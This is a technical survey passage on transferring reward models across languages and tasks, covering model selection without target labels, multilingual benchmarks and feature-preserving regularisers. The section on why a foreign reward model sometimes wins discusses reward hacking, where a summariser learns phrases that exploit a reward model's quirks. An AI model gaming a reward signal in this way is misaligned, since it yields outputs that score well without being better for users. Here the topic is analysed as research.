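Developers have to choose the domain weight, the learning rates and when to stop training without labelled target pairs to test those choices on. Accuracy on held-out source pairs is easy to compute, but it can't distinguish between two models that rank source responses equally well and target responses differently. It also tends to favour a low domain weight, because source accuracy is usually highest when it is the only training objective. In the digit experiments, it would have selected a late checkpoint whose target accuracy had already declined.

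Researchers have mostly avoided the problem of selecting models without target labels by using those labels. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 papers from leading conferences. Official code was available for 35, and the code for at least 32 of those used target labels to select models. Six papers reported using a label-free method, but the code for five of them used target labels, and the code for the sixth used a different label-free method from the one named in the paper.

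Musgrave and colleagues then ran their own tests of the algorithms from 20 papers, with 100 random settings per algorithm and task. Even when they used target labels to choose the settings, the gains were smaller than the published ones. On photographs of office objects from three sources, the source-only model averaged 81.3% accuracy, CORAL 83.2%, MMD 85.1% and DANN 86.7%. The best combination of methods reached 88.7%, and two methods did worse than no adaptation. When they chose settings without target labels, accuracy fell by more than the differences between algorithms. None of the three label-free criteria they tried correlated well with target accuracy, and one seemed to correlate negatively.

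Musgrave, Belongie and Lim found somewhat more support for source accuracy in a larger follow-up, *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022). They saved a million checkpoints from ten algorithms on 31 transfers and tested how well various criteria ranked them. Source accuracy was the best criterion on average for six of the ten algorithms and on two of the four datasets. It did poorly on the other two datasets. Source accuracy can therefore be a reasonable guide, but a developer can't tell from the unlabelled data which kind of dataset they have.

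A criterion for choosing checkpoints can correlate well with true accuracy overall and still pick a poor checkpoint. An ordinary rank correlation counts all checkpoints equally, but a developer uses only the one the criterion ranks first. Musgrave and colleagues therefore gave more weight to checkpoints that ranked high on the criterion or in true accuracy. In one transfer from photographs to art, a criterion based on the model's confidence had an ordinary correlation of 84.5 out of 100 but a weighted correlation of 24.7.

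Several of these criteria work poorly for reward models. Confidence is easy to inflate, because doubling the weights of the reward head makes every prediction more confident without changing any ranking. For example, it turns a score difference of 1 into a difference of 2, which raises the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.88. Some criteria for classifiers also require varied predictions, so that a model can't score well by giving every image the same label. This requirement adds nothing for pairs of responses, because their order is arbitrary and the average prediction over both orders is always one half.

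Another new criterion groups the target features into clusters and checks whether the clusters agree with the predicted labels. The three best combinations of algorithm and criterion all used it. It might work for the safety data on which DIAL did well from ten examples, but good and bad answers on an advice forum probably don't form separate clusters. Work on the problem continues in other fields, for example in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (2026).

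Wu and Choudhury changed the weight decay and learning rate between experiments and evaluated DIAL every 1,000 steps, but they don't state whether they used target labels to choose these settings or the checkpoint. If they did, developers without target labels should expect smaller gains than the published ones.

### Checks that a developer can run

Some checks need no target labels:

1. As a baseline, train a source-only model for the same number of steps, with the domain weight set to zero and everything else unchanged. Run both models with at least three seeds, since a large spread between seeds indicates instability.
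2. Before training, compare the topics, lengths and origins of the two datasets, and make sure that the unlabelled target data contain both responses of each pair. If the target covers only some of the source's topics, match the features within topics.
3. After training, measure how well fresh domain classifiers can separate the finished features, as Ganin and colleagues did. Include at least one classifier that is more powerful than the original adversary.

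None of these can detect reversed preferences, so the developer also needs some labelled target pairs. A hundred pairs are enough to reveal a large failure, but comparing DIAL with the source-only model takes more. Suppose the two models disagree on a fifth of the pairs and DIAL is truly 4 points better, its average gain between languages. The standard error of the measured difference is then about 4.5 points with 100 pairs and 2 points with 500. At $1 to $10 per comparison, 500 pairs would cost $500 to $5,000.

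Using the same pairs to choose a checkpoint and to report its accuracy overstates that accuracy. If 20 models all have a true accuracy of 65% and their errors are independent, the highest score on a sample of 100 pairs will be about 74%. Checkpoints from one training run make similar errors, so the bias is smaller, but a developer should still keep some pairs aside for the final test.

When a developer has 20,000 source pairs and only a few hundred labeled target pairs, the target labels are probably more useful for testing than for training, because they let the developer check whether the adapted model is worse than the one it was meant to improve. Musgrave and colleagues object in their 2021 paper that anyone who has target labels should train on them. The developer can still do so after using them to choose a model.

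The labelled pairs can also help diagnose a failure. If the adapted model does badly, the developer can freeze its features and refit the head on part of the target sample, as Johansson and colleagues did with digits. A head with 2,048 weights can usually fit a few hundred pairs perfectly even if their labels are random, so the refit should penalise large changes from the original weights and be judged only on the remaining pairs. If its accuracy there is clearly higher than the original head's, the features still contain useful information about the target that the original head doesn't use correctly. If it isn't, the same refit on the source-only model's features can show whether the matching removed that information or the sample is too small to find it.

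## Transfer between languages

Many of the problems in the previous section come from the domain loss itself, so a developer can avoid them by leaving it out. This may do little harm when transferring between languages, because language models pretrained on many languages already compute partly similar features for a text and its translation. A reward model trained only on English labels may therefore rank Korean answers reasonably well without further adaptation. Enforcing invariance can help only where the reward model doesn't already transfer well.

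### One reward model for several languages

In 2024, Wu and colleagues tried the simplest form of transfer, training a reward model on human judgments in one language and using it unchanged to improve a language model in another. Their main task was summarisation, with human ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. The base model was mT5-XL, which has 3.7 billion parameters and covers about a hundred languages. They first trained the summariser on example summaries in the target language, but used no preference labels in that language. They then used the reward model either for reinforcement learning or to pick the best of $n$ summaries. The second task was dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian, with a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Reinforcement learning didn't work on the dialogue data, so they used only best-of-$n$ for that task.

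The win rate is how often a judge preferred the improved model's output to the original model's, so 50% means no improvement. For the best language pairs, human judges preferred the improved model's output in more than 70% of cases. People judged only some of the pairs, with 100 or 250 examples each, and two large language models judged the rest. One of them, PaLM-2-L, agreed with the human judges on 65% of English summaries and 66% of Spanish ones, about as often as people agree with each other on this task.

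A weak reward model can still be useful if it has many responses to choose from, which may explain why these win rates are higher than the models' accuracy would suggest. On held-out human judgments in other languages, the reward models did only modestly better than always guessing the more common label. Some of the dialogue models did worse than a rule that always picks the longer response or always the shorter one. If a reward model orders 60% of pairs correctly, and its scores and the true quality are jointly normal, their correlation is $\sin(0.1\pi) = 0.31$. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected response is about $0.31 \times 1.77 = 0.55$ standard deviations better than average. It beats a random response about 65% of the time.

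Accuracy was also a poor guide to which source language to use. Wu and colleagues ranked the source languages for each target by the reward model's accuracy and by the win rate, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.1. This is a reason for caution about DIAL's average gain of 4 points in accuracy between languages, because nobody has checked whether that gain makes a Korean chatbot better.

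An alternative to direct transfer is to translate the labelled data and train a new reward model on it. With best-of-$n$ selection and PaLM-2-L as the judge, direct transfer won 58.8% of comparisons and translation 57.5%, averaged over all 30 pairs of different languages. The difference is small, but direct transfer also takes less work, because one reward model serves every target language.

In DIAL's experiments, by contrast, training on translated labels beat the source-only model. The most likely reason is that DIAL uses Gemma-2b, which Google trained mainly on English text, whereas mT5 was built for many languages. If so, DIAL's critic was partly making up for too little Korean and Thai in the base model's training data.

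Wu and colleagues couldn't predict which languages would transfer well to which. English was most often the best source, but neither the amount of pretraining text in a language nor the amount of preference data explained the ranking. They also tested 123 features of grammar and sound. Before correction for the number of tests, four were significantly related to the win rates, fewer than the six expected by chance. All six languages have plenty of text, so the study couldn't show how transfer weakens when a language has little.

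### Why a foreign reward model sometimes wins

In several cases the foreign reward model gave better results than one trained on the target language's own labels. Wu and colleagues suspect that this is because the foreign model is harder to exploit. Suppose the Spanish ratings favour summaries containing a certain phrase. A Spanish summariser trained against the Spanish reward model will learn to use that phrase, whether or not it makes the summary better. A reward model trained on English ratings has quirks too, but they involve English phrases that a Spanish summariser seldom writes.

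One experiment measured how far each reward model behaves like a simple word counter by fitting a linear model that predicts its reward from the words in a summary. Word counts explained 65% of the variation in scores in the reward model's own language ($R^2 = 0.65$) and 63% in other languages.

This is weak evidence because the gap is tiny and noise could explain it equally well. A reward model is less accurate on foreign text, so its scores there contain more noise, which word counts can't predict. A score that depends on words is also not necessarily bad, since a summary that omits the main character's name is probably worse.

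Their other evidence has a similar problem. Foreign reward models beat native ones less often when the judge was a reward model trained on the target language than when it was a large language model. That fits the hypothesis, because a reward model judge would share the native model's quirks. But the native runs were optimised to score well with that kind of judge, so they would have an advantage even if the hypothesis were wrong.

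If the foreign reward model is safer because its quirks don't transfer, invariance could remove that advantage. Training that gives a Spanish phrase the same features as its English counterpart would also transfer any undue reward for that phrase, because the domain loss can't separate quirks from the rest of what the reward model learned. A summariser could then exploit English quirks in Spanish.

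### English labels against translated ones

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison. They collected 86,000 English preference pairs, machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a separate reward model on each version. They then tested the models on translations of RewardBench. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly in the target language.

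| Test language | Llama-3.2-3B, translated labels | Llama-3.2-3B, English labels | Qwen2.5-3B, translated labels | Qwen2.5-3B, English labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 |

For these multilingual base models, training on English labels gave higher accuracy than training on translated ones in all eight comparisons. But much of the lead comes from the reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and programming. On Chinese reasoning, Llama's accuracy was 79.3% with English labels and 52.6% with translated ones. On ordinary Chinese chat, the English labels did worse, with 54.7% against 68.7%. Without reasoning, the translated labels are ahead in Chinese by 2 to 3 points for both base models. One possible reason is that machine translation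 damages code and formulas, in which case we could learn little about transfer between languages from the reasoning results.

The comparison also leaves out native Korean or Chinese preferences. All the labels used in training and testing come from the English data, either directly or through translation, so the result does not show that English labels are better than native ones.

### Where transfer weakens

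Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-RewardBench*, translated about 2,900 English test pairs into 23 languages to measure how much performance dropped outside English for a wide range of models. Every model did worse on average on the translations than on the originals. Language models prompted to choose the better of two responses lost about 3% on average, while classifier reward models, which have a scalar head, lost more than 8%, and the worst of them more than 13%.

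Accuracy varied widely between the languages in these averages. Tülu 2.5, a classifier with 13 billion parameters, got 75.2% of the pairs right in Portuguese and 56.3% in Hindi. A newer classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 79.8% in Spanish to 64.0% in Hebrew. GPT-4 Turbo, which simply answered a prompt, scored between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language. Accuracy was generally higher in languages with more training data.

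Some of the measured gap comes from the test's translations rather than the reward models. When Gureja and colleagues replaced translations from NLLB, which DIAL's experiments also used, with better ones from Google Translate, accuracy rose by 1 to 3%. A bad translation can remove the difference that made one response better, making it impossible for any reward model to detect.

Transfer works less well for languages with very little text. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested two open reward models on Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, four languages of India, using translated pairs that they had corrected by hand. Accuracy was often close to 50%. They then tried to improve it without retraining the reward model, by adding examples before the prompt. For each response, a second network, the retriever, chooses these examples, which are pairs of good and bad responses from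 related languages with more data, such as Hindi or Bengali. The table shows the results for the larger reward model on a safety dataset. The middle column shows results for an earlier retriever trained to find relevant examples.

| Language | No examples | Relevant examples | RELIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 54.3% | 58.7% | 64.3% |
| Santali | 43.8% | 46.7% | 67.9% |
| Manipuri | 47.9% | 54.2% | 62.8% |
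| Odia | 62.5% | 71.7% | 77.7% |

The gains are large, but RELIC's retriever trains on responses in the target language labelled good or bad. It learns to pick the examples that most raise the score of a good response or most lower the score of a bad one. At test time it picks examples for each response separately, so the two responses in a pair get different contexts. The retriever may therefore have learned to distinguish good Santali responses from bad ones itself, and to pick examples that raise or lower the scores to match. A plain classifier trained on the same labels would be a useful baseline, but Ghosal and colleagues don't include one among the four methods they compare with RELIC.

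These languages most need help, but feature matching is probably least reliable for them because it depends on how well the network already separates good answers from bad ones. In Ghosal and colleagues' plots of the larger reward model's features, safe and unsafe Santali responses are mixed together. A critic could shift the Santali features as a group to overlap with the English ones, but it would have no information about which Santali responses are safe. More Santali text in pretraining would probably help more, if it can be found.

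### Results from 2026

For languages with more text, newer base models have raised accuracy substantially. *CroCo* reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averages 88.2% accuracy on M-RewardBench pairs across the 23 languages, while the best classifier in Gureja and colleagues' 2024 comparison averaged 76.2%. The Skywork model learned preferences from English data only, without a domain loss, and its multilingual ability comes from its base model, Qwen3.

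*CroCo* also tests whether such a model's scores are good enough to train a chatbot on. For each prompt, the chatbot writes 64 responses in the target language and the Skywork model scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one, and the response scoring closest to two standard deviations below the average becomes the rejected one. The lowest-scoring response is not used because earlier work in English had found it less useful as a contrast. The chatbot then trains directly on these pairs.

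With a Qwen model as the judge, the trained chatbots beat the models they were trained from in all 11 languages tested, including Irish, Maltese and Welsh. In the seven main languages, EuroLLM-9B won between 53.8% and 58.4% of comparisons, and a smaller model, aya-3B, won between 55.5% and 66.3%. But the judge and the reward model both come from the Qwen family and may have similar biases. With a Mistral judge, EuroLLM's win rates fell to between 51.1% and 56.9%, and aya-3B's fell slightly below 50% in Danish and English. The Mistral judge is less accurate than the Qwen judge on M-RewardBench, so it's hard to know which margins are more reliable.

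A reward model can score answers wrongly in a new language, but what the chatbot has learned may also fail to carry over. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) isolate the second problem in *GRPO Beyond English*. They trained nine models on reasoning puzzles with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. A program checked the answers, so the reward was equally reliable in every language and no human preferences were involved.

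Training on English puzzles raised accuracy on French ones by 21.8 percentage points, compared with 25.6 for training in French. The figures were 18.9 and 31.2 for Telugu, and 17.3 and 32.2 for Swahili. English training therefore produced about 85% of the gain from same-language training in French, but only 54% in Swahili. Some combinations of model and training language also caused large losses on other tasks in other languages, which an average over languages would hide. Skills therefore don't transfer completely even with a perfect reward signal, and a better reward model can't close that part of the gap.

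### Encoders trained to ignore language

Well before DIAL, researchers tried to make multilingual models represent different languages similarly. Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Do Explicit Alignments Robustly Improve Multilingual Encoders?*, tested several ways of doing this with translated sentences. An encoder is a model that turns text into features without generating text. Their methods had an advantage over DIAL's critic because they used an automatic aligner to match English words with their foreign counterparts.

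The simplest method minimises the squared distance between the features of the two words. To prevent collapse to a single vector, it needs an extra term that keeps the encoder near its starting point. Wu and Dredze proposed a contrastive loss instead. If $s_i$ is an English word's feature vector and $t_i$ its translation's, the loss in one direction is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(s_i,t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(s_i,t_j)/\tau)},$$

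where $\mathrm{sim}$ is a learned similarity, $\tau = 0.1$, and the sum runs over all $B$ foreign words in the batch. The translation only has to be more similar than the other words are. Mapping everything to one vector gives a loss of $\ln B$, which is 4.85 for a batch of 128, so collapse no longer pays.

They then trained each encoder on English labels for four tasks and tested it on nine languages, with five random seeds. The table gives the average scores. Those for the contrastive loss use its stricter version, which also requires a word to be less similar to other words in its own language.

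| Encoder | Inference | Names | Parts of speech | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 70.1 | 67.7 | 78.3 | 52.6 |
| mBERT, aligned | 70.4 | 67.7 | 79.0 | 53.0 |
| XLM-R base | 76.4 | 66.4 | 81.2 | 57.3 |
| XLM-R base, aligned | 76.0 | 66.1 | 81.4 | 57.4 |
| XLM-R large | 80.4 | 71.0 | 82.6 | 59.4 |

The improvements that earlier papers had reported from alignment mostly disappeared when Wu and Dredze averaged over several random seeds. Alignment improved mBERT, the older encoder, by less than a point and did not help XLM-R, which was trained on far more text. Switching to the larger XLM-R added between 1.4 and 4.6 points.

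Adversarial training has had a mixed record too. In *UniBERT*, Avram, Lupaşcu and colleagues (2025) pretrained small encoders on Wikipedia in 107 languages, with an adversarial classifier that tries to identify the language from the features. They report that fine-tuning on all languages together, instead of one at a time, gave an average relative improvement of 7.72%, compared with 1.17% for larger models. This doesn't measure what the adversary contributed, and small models might benefit more from extra fine-tuning data anyway. The largest UniBERT has 87 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of a modern reward model.

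UniBERT's adversary may also not work as intended. In DANN, the classifier keeps learning to tell the domains apart, but UniBERT flips the sign of the classifier's whole loss. If the classifier's weights follow the flipped loss, it learns to predict the wrong language, and the encoder can help it by keeping the languages easy to distinguish. Avram and colleagues themselves describe an earlier use of this technique, on historical Romanian texts, as making the domains' features *more* distinct.

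Hong and colleagues have the most direct evidence on reward models, and it points against making languages alike. They took the same passage in five languages, stacked the five feature vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_5$. Their measure is the share of the largest:

$$f = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \sigma_3 + \sigma_4 + \sigma_5}.$$

$f$ is 1 if the five vectors all lie along one line and 0.2 if they have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other. Training on English preferences changed $f$ least from its value in the base model, and training on Korean preferences raised it most. Training on translated labels made the languages more alike, and the models trained this way did worse on average.

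This doesn't prove that similarity between languages is harmful, because $f$ is also close to 1 for a network that gives all texts nearly the same vector. To distinguish a model that has learned to recognise translations from one that has lost information about everything, one would also have to compute $f$ for five unrelated passages. If it rises there as well, the features are collapsing. Noise in the translated labels might cause both the collapse and the lower accuracy.

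Still, the result agrees with what Le and colleagues found for ANCHOR, which keeps a reward model's features close to those of the pretrained model. When the base model is a strong multilingual one, a second loss term may help more by preserving its features than by matching them across languages.

### Whether readers want the same answers

The hypothesis assumes both that the network represents different languages in compatible ways and that people who speak different languages prefer the same answers. Translated benchmarks can't test the second assumption because they reuse the English labels. Suppose Korean readers disagree with those labels on a fifth of the pairs. A reward model that predicted Korean readers' preferences perfectly would score 80% on the translated benchmark, lower than the 100% scored by a model that copied the English labels.

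Translation also limits which differences between answers a benchmark can test. Korean verb endings show how formal a speaker is being, and choosing the wrong level can offend. English has no equivalent, so a translation system is likely to give both answers in a pair the same level. A translated benchmark therefore has few pairs in which this kind of politeness determines which answer is better. Gureja and colleagues also removed prompts that depend on English words or grammar. That makes sense for a benchmark that has to work in 23 languages, but it leaves the prompts on which languages differ least.

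Wu and colleagues' experiments are better evidence, because people rated the summaries in each language separately. When a reward model trained on one group's ratings helps produce summaries that another group prefers, the two groups must share some standards. Summaries are a favourable case, however, because readers anywhere are likely to want them to be accurate and readable. Preferences about how direct personal advice should be, or when a chatbot should refuse to help, would be a harder test.

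Gureja and colleagues have a little evidence on refusals. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with the English labels on 84.1%, 86.7% and 80.0% of the translated pairs, respectively. Most disagreements were about safety, where the native speaker preferred a helpful answer to a refusal even though the benchmark counts that answer as harmful. Gureja and colleagues treated these choices as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators and updated the labels. After this and some filtering, agreement rose to between 94% and 98%.

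That is a reasonable procedure for a benchmark meant to test whether models refuse harmful requests, but it would remove any evidence that Indonesian readers have different views on when to refuse. One example is a question about what happens if someone deliberately takes a lot of sleeping pills. One response declines to answer, and the other explains that this can cause serious complications and even death. It isn't obvious that the refusal is better, in Indonesian or in English.

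That is also why the disagreements don't establish a cultural difference. English speakers disagree with one another as well, as Ouyang and colleagues' labellers often did, though on pairs that were probably less clear-cut. To find a difference between communities, researchers need several labels from each community on the same pairs. Let $p$ be the share of people in one community who prefer the first response in a pair, and $q$ the share in the other. Two people from the same community agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ or $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, and two people from different communities agree with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. The average of the first two minus the third is exactly

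$$(p-q)^2.$$

Real differences between communities have a small effect on agreement, because the drop in agreement on each pair is the square of the difference in preference rates. Suppose two communities judge nine tenths of all pairs alike, but on the remaining tenth 80% of one community prefers the first response and only 20% of the other does. Agreement between the communities is then 3.6 percentage points lower than agreement within them. If two labellers from each community judge 500 pairs, the standard error of that difference is about 1.5 points, so 2,000 labels would be barely enough to detect it. It would be much cheaper to start with the prompts where a difference is most likely, such as requests for personal advice or borderline safety questions, and to have native speakers write some of the responses.

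## Transfer between tasks and from easy to hard work

In the translation experiments, every Korean answer had an English original, so a network could in principle give both the same features. An essay has no such counterpart among short argument fragments. The fragments that a good essay should resemble depend on what makes an essay good, which may differ from what makes a fragment good.

### When the target task has new criteria

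Suppose readers judge a fragment only by its clarity, but judge an essay by its clarity plus its organisation. If both qualities are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a reward model that measures clarity perfectly has a correlation of 0.71 with essay quality and orders 75% of essay pairs correctly. If organisation counts twice as much as clarity, the correlation falls to 0.45 and the accuracy to 65%. The model already measures clarity perfectly in both cases, so measuring it more consistently across the two tasks can't raise these figures.

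Matching the features could even make transfer worse. Fragments are too short to differ much in organisation, while essays differ a lot. A feature that records organisation therefore helps to tell the domains apart, and the domain loss trains the network to discard it. This is the information loss described earlier, and here it affects the quality that makes the target task harder. If a developer later collected a few hundred essay grades, the reward head might be unable to learn from them how to judge organisation.

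A feature that people prefer in one task can also be one they disfavour in another. Le and colleagues compared response lengths in six public preference datasets. The preferred response was the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs in the three datasets about helpfulness, but in only 34% to 43% of pairs in the three about harmlessness. A reward model that learned to favour length from the helpfulness datasets would be wrong more often than right if it applied the same rule to the harmlessness datasets.

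### Good on one dataset, poor on another

The main experiments by Le and colleagues stay within one category at a time, which should make transfer easier. They also imitate the problem of people supervising a model on tasks too hard for them to judge its output reliably. A small model stands in for the people. It trains on half of a dataset's labels and then estimates, for each pair in the other half, the probability that the first response is better. A larger model learns from these estimates, a set-up known as weak-to-strong generalisation. The researchers then test the larger model on the same dataset and on two others in the same category.

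The table shows the accuracy of models with eight billion parameters. Models in the first three rows were trained on HelpSteer3. In the last row, each model was trained on the original labels of its column's dataset, so the row serves as a target-label ceiling.

| Training labels | Llama: HelpSteer3 | Llama: Anthropic Helpful | Llama: UltraFeedback | Qwen: HelpSteer3 | Qwen: Anthropic Helpful | Qwen: UltraFeedback |
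|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% | 79.2% | 58.4% | 71.9% |
| Small model's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% | 72.7% | 59.4% | 67.6% |
| Small model's labels, with ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% | 76.1% | 56.8% | 72.1% |
| Tested dataset's own labels | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% | 79.2% | 71.3% | 77.4% |

Even with the original labels, a model that gets 79% of HelpSteer3 pairs right gets only about 60% right on Anthropic Helpful. A developer who tested it only on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs would not see this drop. The datasets differ in several ways, including how their labels were collected and the length of their preferred responses, which average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which difference causes the drop.

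The weak labels account for only about a fifth of the loss in transfer. Over all 24 transfers, a model trained on the source's original labels scores 5.2 points lower on average than one trained on the target's own labels. With the small model's labels and ordinary training, the gap is 6.4 points, so better supervision on the source would remove only 1.2 points. Methods that use unlabelled target text could recover at most the other 5.2 points. Some of that remaining gap probably reflects real differences in what the labellers preferred, which can't be learned from unlabelled text.

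### Holding the features in place

ANCHOR is the penalty with which Le and colleagues keep the features near their pretrained values. Let $h_t(x,y)$ be the last-layer vector at token $t$ of a response, $h^0_t(x,y)$ the same vector in a frozen copy of the pretrained model, $n_y$ the number of tokens in the response and $d$ the length of the vector. For a pair of responses $y_a$ and $y_b$, the loss is

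$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda \sum_{y \in \{y_a, y_b\}} \frac{1}{n_y\, d} \sum_{t=1}^{n_y} \big\|h_t(x,y) - h^0_t(x,y)\big\|_2^2.$$

The frozen copy is needed only during training, which takes about 14% longer. Le and colleagues set $\lambda$ to $10^{-4}$. At that value, the penalty would be only 0.01 per response even if every entry of every vector moved by 10, so it restrains large movements and hardly affects small ones. Values of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$ did no better in any of nine tests and usually did worse. Since the best value was the smallest they tried, a smaller one might do better.

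The headline result, that ANCHOR was best or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons, is less impressive than it seems. Twelve of the comparisons measure accuracy on the source dataset, and 24 measure the gain on other datasets. The last 24 repeat those gains with a deduction for any model that falls below its small teacher on the source dataset. ANCHOR never does, so the deduction can only lower its competitors' scores. By the researchers' count, ANCHOR had the best accuracy on the other datasets in 11 of 24 transfers. Its accuracy on those datasets was on average 0.9 points higher than that of ordinary training.

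The failed transfer mentioned earlier was from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful with Qwen. ANCHOR's 56.8% was the lowest of the four methods, and changing $\lambda$ or the layer did not help. SEAM, a competing method in which the large pretrained model writes reasons for and against each response before the small model chooses, reached 67.6%. But on HelpSteer3, SEAM was 11.6 points worse than its teacher. SEAM's labels fitted the source worst but transferred best, which is hard to explain if both datasets reward the same qualities.

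Other ways of limiting how much the model changes gave part of ANCHOR's benefit. With Llama trained on HelpSteer3, ordinary training beat the small teacher by an average of 3.1 points on the other two datasets. Stopping early raised this to 5.0 points, and penalizing changes to the weights raised it to 6.6, compared with 8.1 for ANCHOR. A standard weight penalty therefore gave about 70% of ANCHOR's improvement over ordinary training in this setting. The remaining 30% suggests that where the features move matters, as well as how far the weights move.

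In another test that supports this, Le and colleagues froze the trained features and fitted a new linear head to the original HelpSteer3 labels. On Anthropic Helpful, the new head reached 60.0% with ANCHOR's features and 55.1% with those from ordinary training. The anchored features evidently contain more information that a linear head can use on other data, although the difference on UltraFeedback was less than a point.

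### Preserving features by predicting text

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, had pursued the same aim without a frozen copy. They kept the language model's original output layer next to the new reward head and trained it to go on predicting text from the same features. DIAL's baseline with a source text loss works in much the same way. The total loss is

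$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi(y^+ \mid x)$ is the probability that the output layer gives to the preferred response. For a long response the logarithm is a large negative number, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is then almost exactly $\beta$ times the ordinary text-prediction loss.

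The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from the training collection and on two other preference datasets. In the frozen model, only the reward head trains.

| Training pairs | Model | Same collection | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Frozen features | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Ordinary training | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
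| 400,000 | Frozen features | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Ordinary training | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

With 40,000 pairs, training the features raises accuracy by 4.9 points on the source, but by only 1.7 and 0.9 points on the other two datasets, so most of what the network learned was useful only on the source. The text loss improves accuracy far more on the new datasets than on the source. But the frozen model does worst on all three, so leaving the pretrained features unchanged isn't enough. These results are consistent with ANCHOR working best with a small $\lambda$.

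The benefit may depend on the base model. When *GRAM* tested the text loss again on Llama models, the loss raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 76.0% to 79.7% for the model with eight billion parameters, but lowered it from 76.1% to 72.4% for the model with three billion.

ANCHOR and the text loss are meant to preserve the pretrained features, on the assumption that these already suit both tasks and that fine-tuning on one task damages them. DIAL uses feature matching, which is based on the opposite assumption that the features don't yet line up. Preserving the features keeps good essays near good fragments if the pretrained network already puts them there, but it also helps keep the mistake in place if the network puts good essays near bad fragments.

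A developer could also use both. A Wasserstein critic with a slope of 1 and a weight of $\lambda$ pulls a target feature towards the source with the constant force $\lambda$. A penalty of $\kappa s^2$ on the distance $s$ that the feature has moved resists with the force $2\kappa s$. The two balance at

$$s = \frac{\lambda}{2\kappa},$$

however far apart the domains are. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 0.001$, the feature would move 5 units and stop, even if the source were 50 units away. Such limited matching might suit tasks that share only some of their criteria, but neither Wu and Choudhury nor Le and colleagues tried the combination.

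### Learning from responses before preferences

*GRAM* uses unlabelled responses in a separate stage before preference training. Its reward model has no scalar head. It is a language model that reads a prompt with two responses and outputs "A" or "B" for the better one. In the first stage it learns to write both responses from the prompt alone, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = -\log \pi\big([y_a, y_b] \mid x\big).$$

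This needs no labels, and it exposes the model to the different ways of answering one prompt. In the second stage the model learns from labelled pairs, with a correction against overconfidence called label smoothing. If $z$ is the difference between the model's raw scores for the right and the wrong letter, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma(z) + \epsilon z.$$

The loss is lowest where $\sigma(z) = 1 - \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, raising the model's confidence above 90% does not reduce the loss, so training does not reward shortcuts that push confidence on the source data past that level.

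On RewardBench, a scalar reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.1%, a generative one scored 80.0%, and adding label smoothing to the generative model raised its score to 80.7%. The complete method scored 85.1%. More than half of the 11-point gain thus comes from reading both responses together and answering in words, and most of the rest comes from the unlabelled stage.

A test on summaries separates the value of unlabelled text in general from the value of unlabelled text from the target task. All four models in the test received 5,000 labelled summary pairs.

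| Unlabelled pairs in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General, without summaries | 67.4% |
| General, including summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

Responses to unrelated tasks account for 10.9 of the 18.2 points, and the switch to summaries accounts for the other 7.3. A model trained on general preferences and then on 3,000 labelled summaries reached an accuracy of 75.6%, compared with 77.8% for a model trained on all 92,000. This suggests that good pretraining reduces the number of target labels a developer needs, though the experiment doesn't show what would happen without any.

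### A common scale for quality

Preference pairs say which response is better but not whether either is any good, and this omission matters more when the tasks differ. The winner of a poor pair of essays may be worse than the loser of a good pair. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) deals with this by having the model assign probabilities to ratings from 1 to 9. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the ratings of the preferred and the rejected response, training raises

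$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} P(s^+ = i)\,P(s^- < i).$$

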